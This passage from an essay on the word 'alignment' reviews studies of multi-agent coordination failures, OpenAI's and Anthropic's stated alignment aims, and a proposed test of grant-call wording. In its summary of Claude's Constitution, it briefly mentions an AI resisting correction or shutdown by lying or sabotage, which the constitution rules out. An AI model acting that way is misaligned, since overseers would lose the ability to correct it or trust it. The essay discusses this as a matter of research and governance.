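This result supports the people who want more research on coordination. The agents shared a goal and a model, and many were doing just what they had been told, so training each one to follow instructions more closely might not have helped, but a rule about who was responsible did. However, Srinivasan and colleagues also needed a standard for judging the teams' choices as worse, and they used the choice of a single aligned agent.

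Agents that work for different people have further problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. In one of its four settings, a fully booked clinic, an agent had to fit in an urgent patient by moving somebody's routine appointment to another time. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, groups of Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded 70 percent of the time and the single agent 85 percent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 57 and 93 percent.

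In 80 percent of the cases that the Opus 5 groups missed, some agent had all the facts by the end, so missing information was only part of the problem. The agents often booked a later day rather than move a routine appointment. The Opus 5 groups even did better when their agents could not message each other.

Clear rules helped a lot. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on what other callers reported, and book before the call ended. With these rules, the Opus 5 groups succeeded 95 percent of the time across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84 percent for a single agent without them. But the rules were specific to the clinic. In another setting, where agents shared a group order, putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference.

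Agents can also get in each other's way because they are too much alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning kept avoiding the road that had been less crowded, even though their journeys on the other road were long. Of 240 people, 129 had average journey times under an hour, but no agent did. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a partial fix. Groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete. With one model, they averaged 6 jobs without help and 7.25 when each agent received a different number, which gave them a way to act differently. When all nine received the same number, the average fell to about 5.

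Training every agent to one standard may not make a group of them safe. If a hospital's agents all correctly judge that scanner B is the least busy, they will all send their patients there.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic describe their aims

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set out to make advanced AI "aligned with human values and follow human intent". The plan, reproduced in *OpenAI's alignment plans*, called deciding "to whom these systems should be aligned" an important challenge but left it for another occasion. Critics of the word worry about a similar pattern, in which researchers study how to direct AI towards a goal and postpone choosing the goal.

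A later statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, is broader. It counts an AI as misaligned when its behaviour is "not in line with relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". This definition covers much of Gabriel's list but doesn't rank the targets for cases where they conflict. The company treats "societal disruption", including shifts in a society's values, as a separate kind of failure, so it already accepts part of Großmann's third claim, that alignment isn't enough. It also expects decisions about how AI behaves to change along with human values, so it doesn't assume a fixed target.

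In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), has since divided the subject into "goal alignment" and "value alignment". Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given, which includes working with people to understand what they want. Value alignment is whether it holds to broad principles in unfamiliar situations and acts with honesty and "love for humanity". This resembles the split between aimability and goalcraft, but both of Pachocki's terms describe the AI, and neither covers how people should choose the goals and principles.

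In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and describe the company's dealings with Claude as "an ongoing and evolving relationship". Anthropic promises to explain its reasoning, develop ways for Claude to disagree, ask for Claude's feedback on major decisions that affect it, and give it more autonomy as trust grows. The document also rejects the idea that good values are a fixed set of correct ones. Some of this resembles mutual adjustment, and the promises resemble agreed terms.

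But the relationship is very unequal. Claude may object to an instruction and decline to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it must not resist correction or shutdown by lying or sabotage. Anthropic makes the final decision on such matters through its official processes. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to keep to this even if it doesn't accept their reasons, because nobody can yet verify whether its values are good enough to trust. They also acknowledge that Anthropic has commercial motives and far more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child. So a developer can talk about a relationship and still require the AI to do most of the adapting where safety is at stake.

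### Would another word lead to different research?

The case that the word "alignment" influences what researchers work on rests on argument and on patterns in the literature. The Twitter polls show that people disagree about what the word means, but not that this disagreement affects which projects they choose. Smart and colleagues' figures and the gaps that the review of 411 papers found are consistent with the word narrowing people's attention, but also with researchers simply preferring problems with easily collected data and clear scores.

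Some of the history suggests that the word has fairly little influence on what researchers work on. They dropped much of the Berkeley Model but kept "alignment", and *Aligning AI Teams* studies coordination under the old word. A name could still matter in less visible ways, for example by affecting who applies for a grant or which experts a hospital thinks to invite.

A funder could test this fairly cheaply by randomly sending applicants one of three versions of a call for research on the sepsis assistant. The first would ask researchers to "align" the assistant with the staff, and the second would ask them to help the assistant and the staff "coordinate". The third would keep "align" but require applicants to state what the target is, whose it is and who may change it. Reviewers who didn't know which version an applicant had received would record what each proposal planned to measure. If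 the second version produced more studies of skills over time or of patients' right to appeal, the word's critics would have real evidence. If only the third made a difference, researchers could keep the word and follow Kirk and colleagues' advice about defining it.
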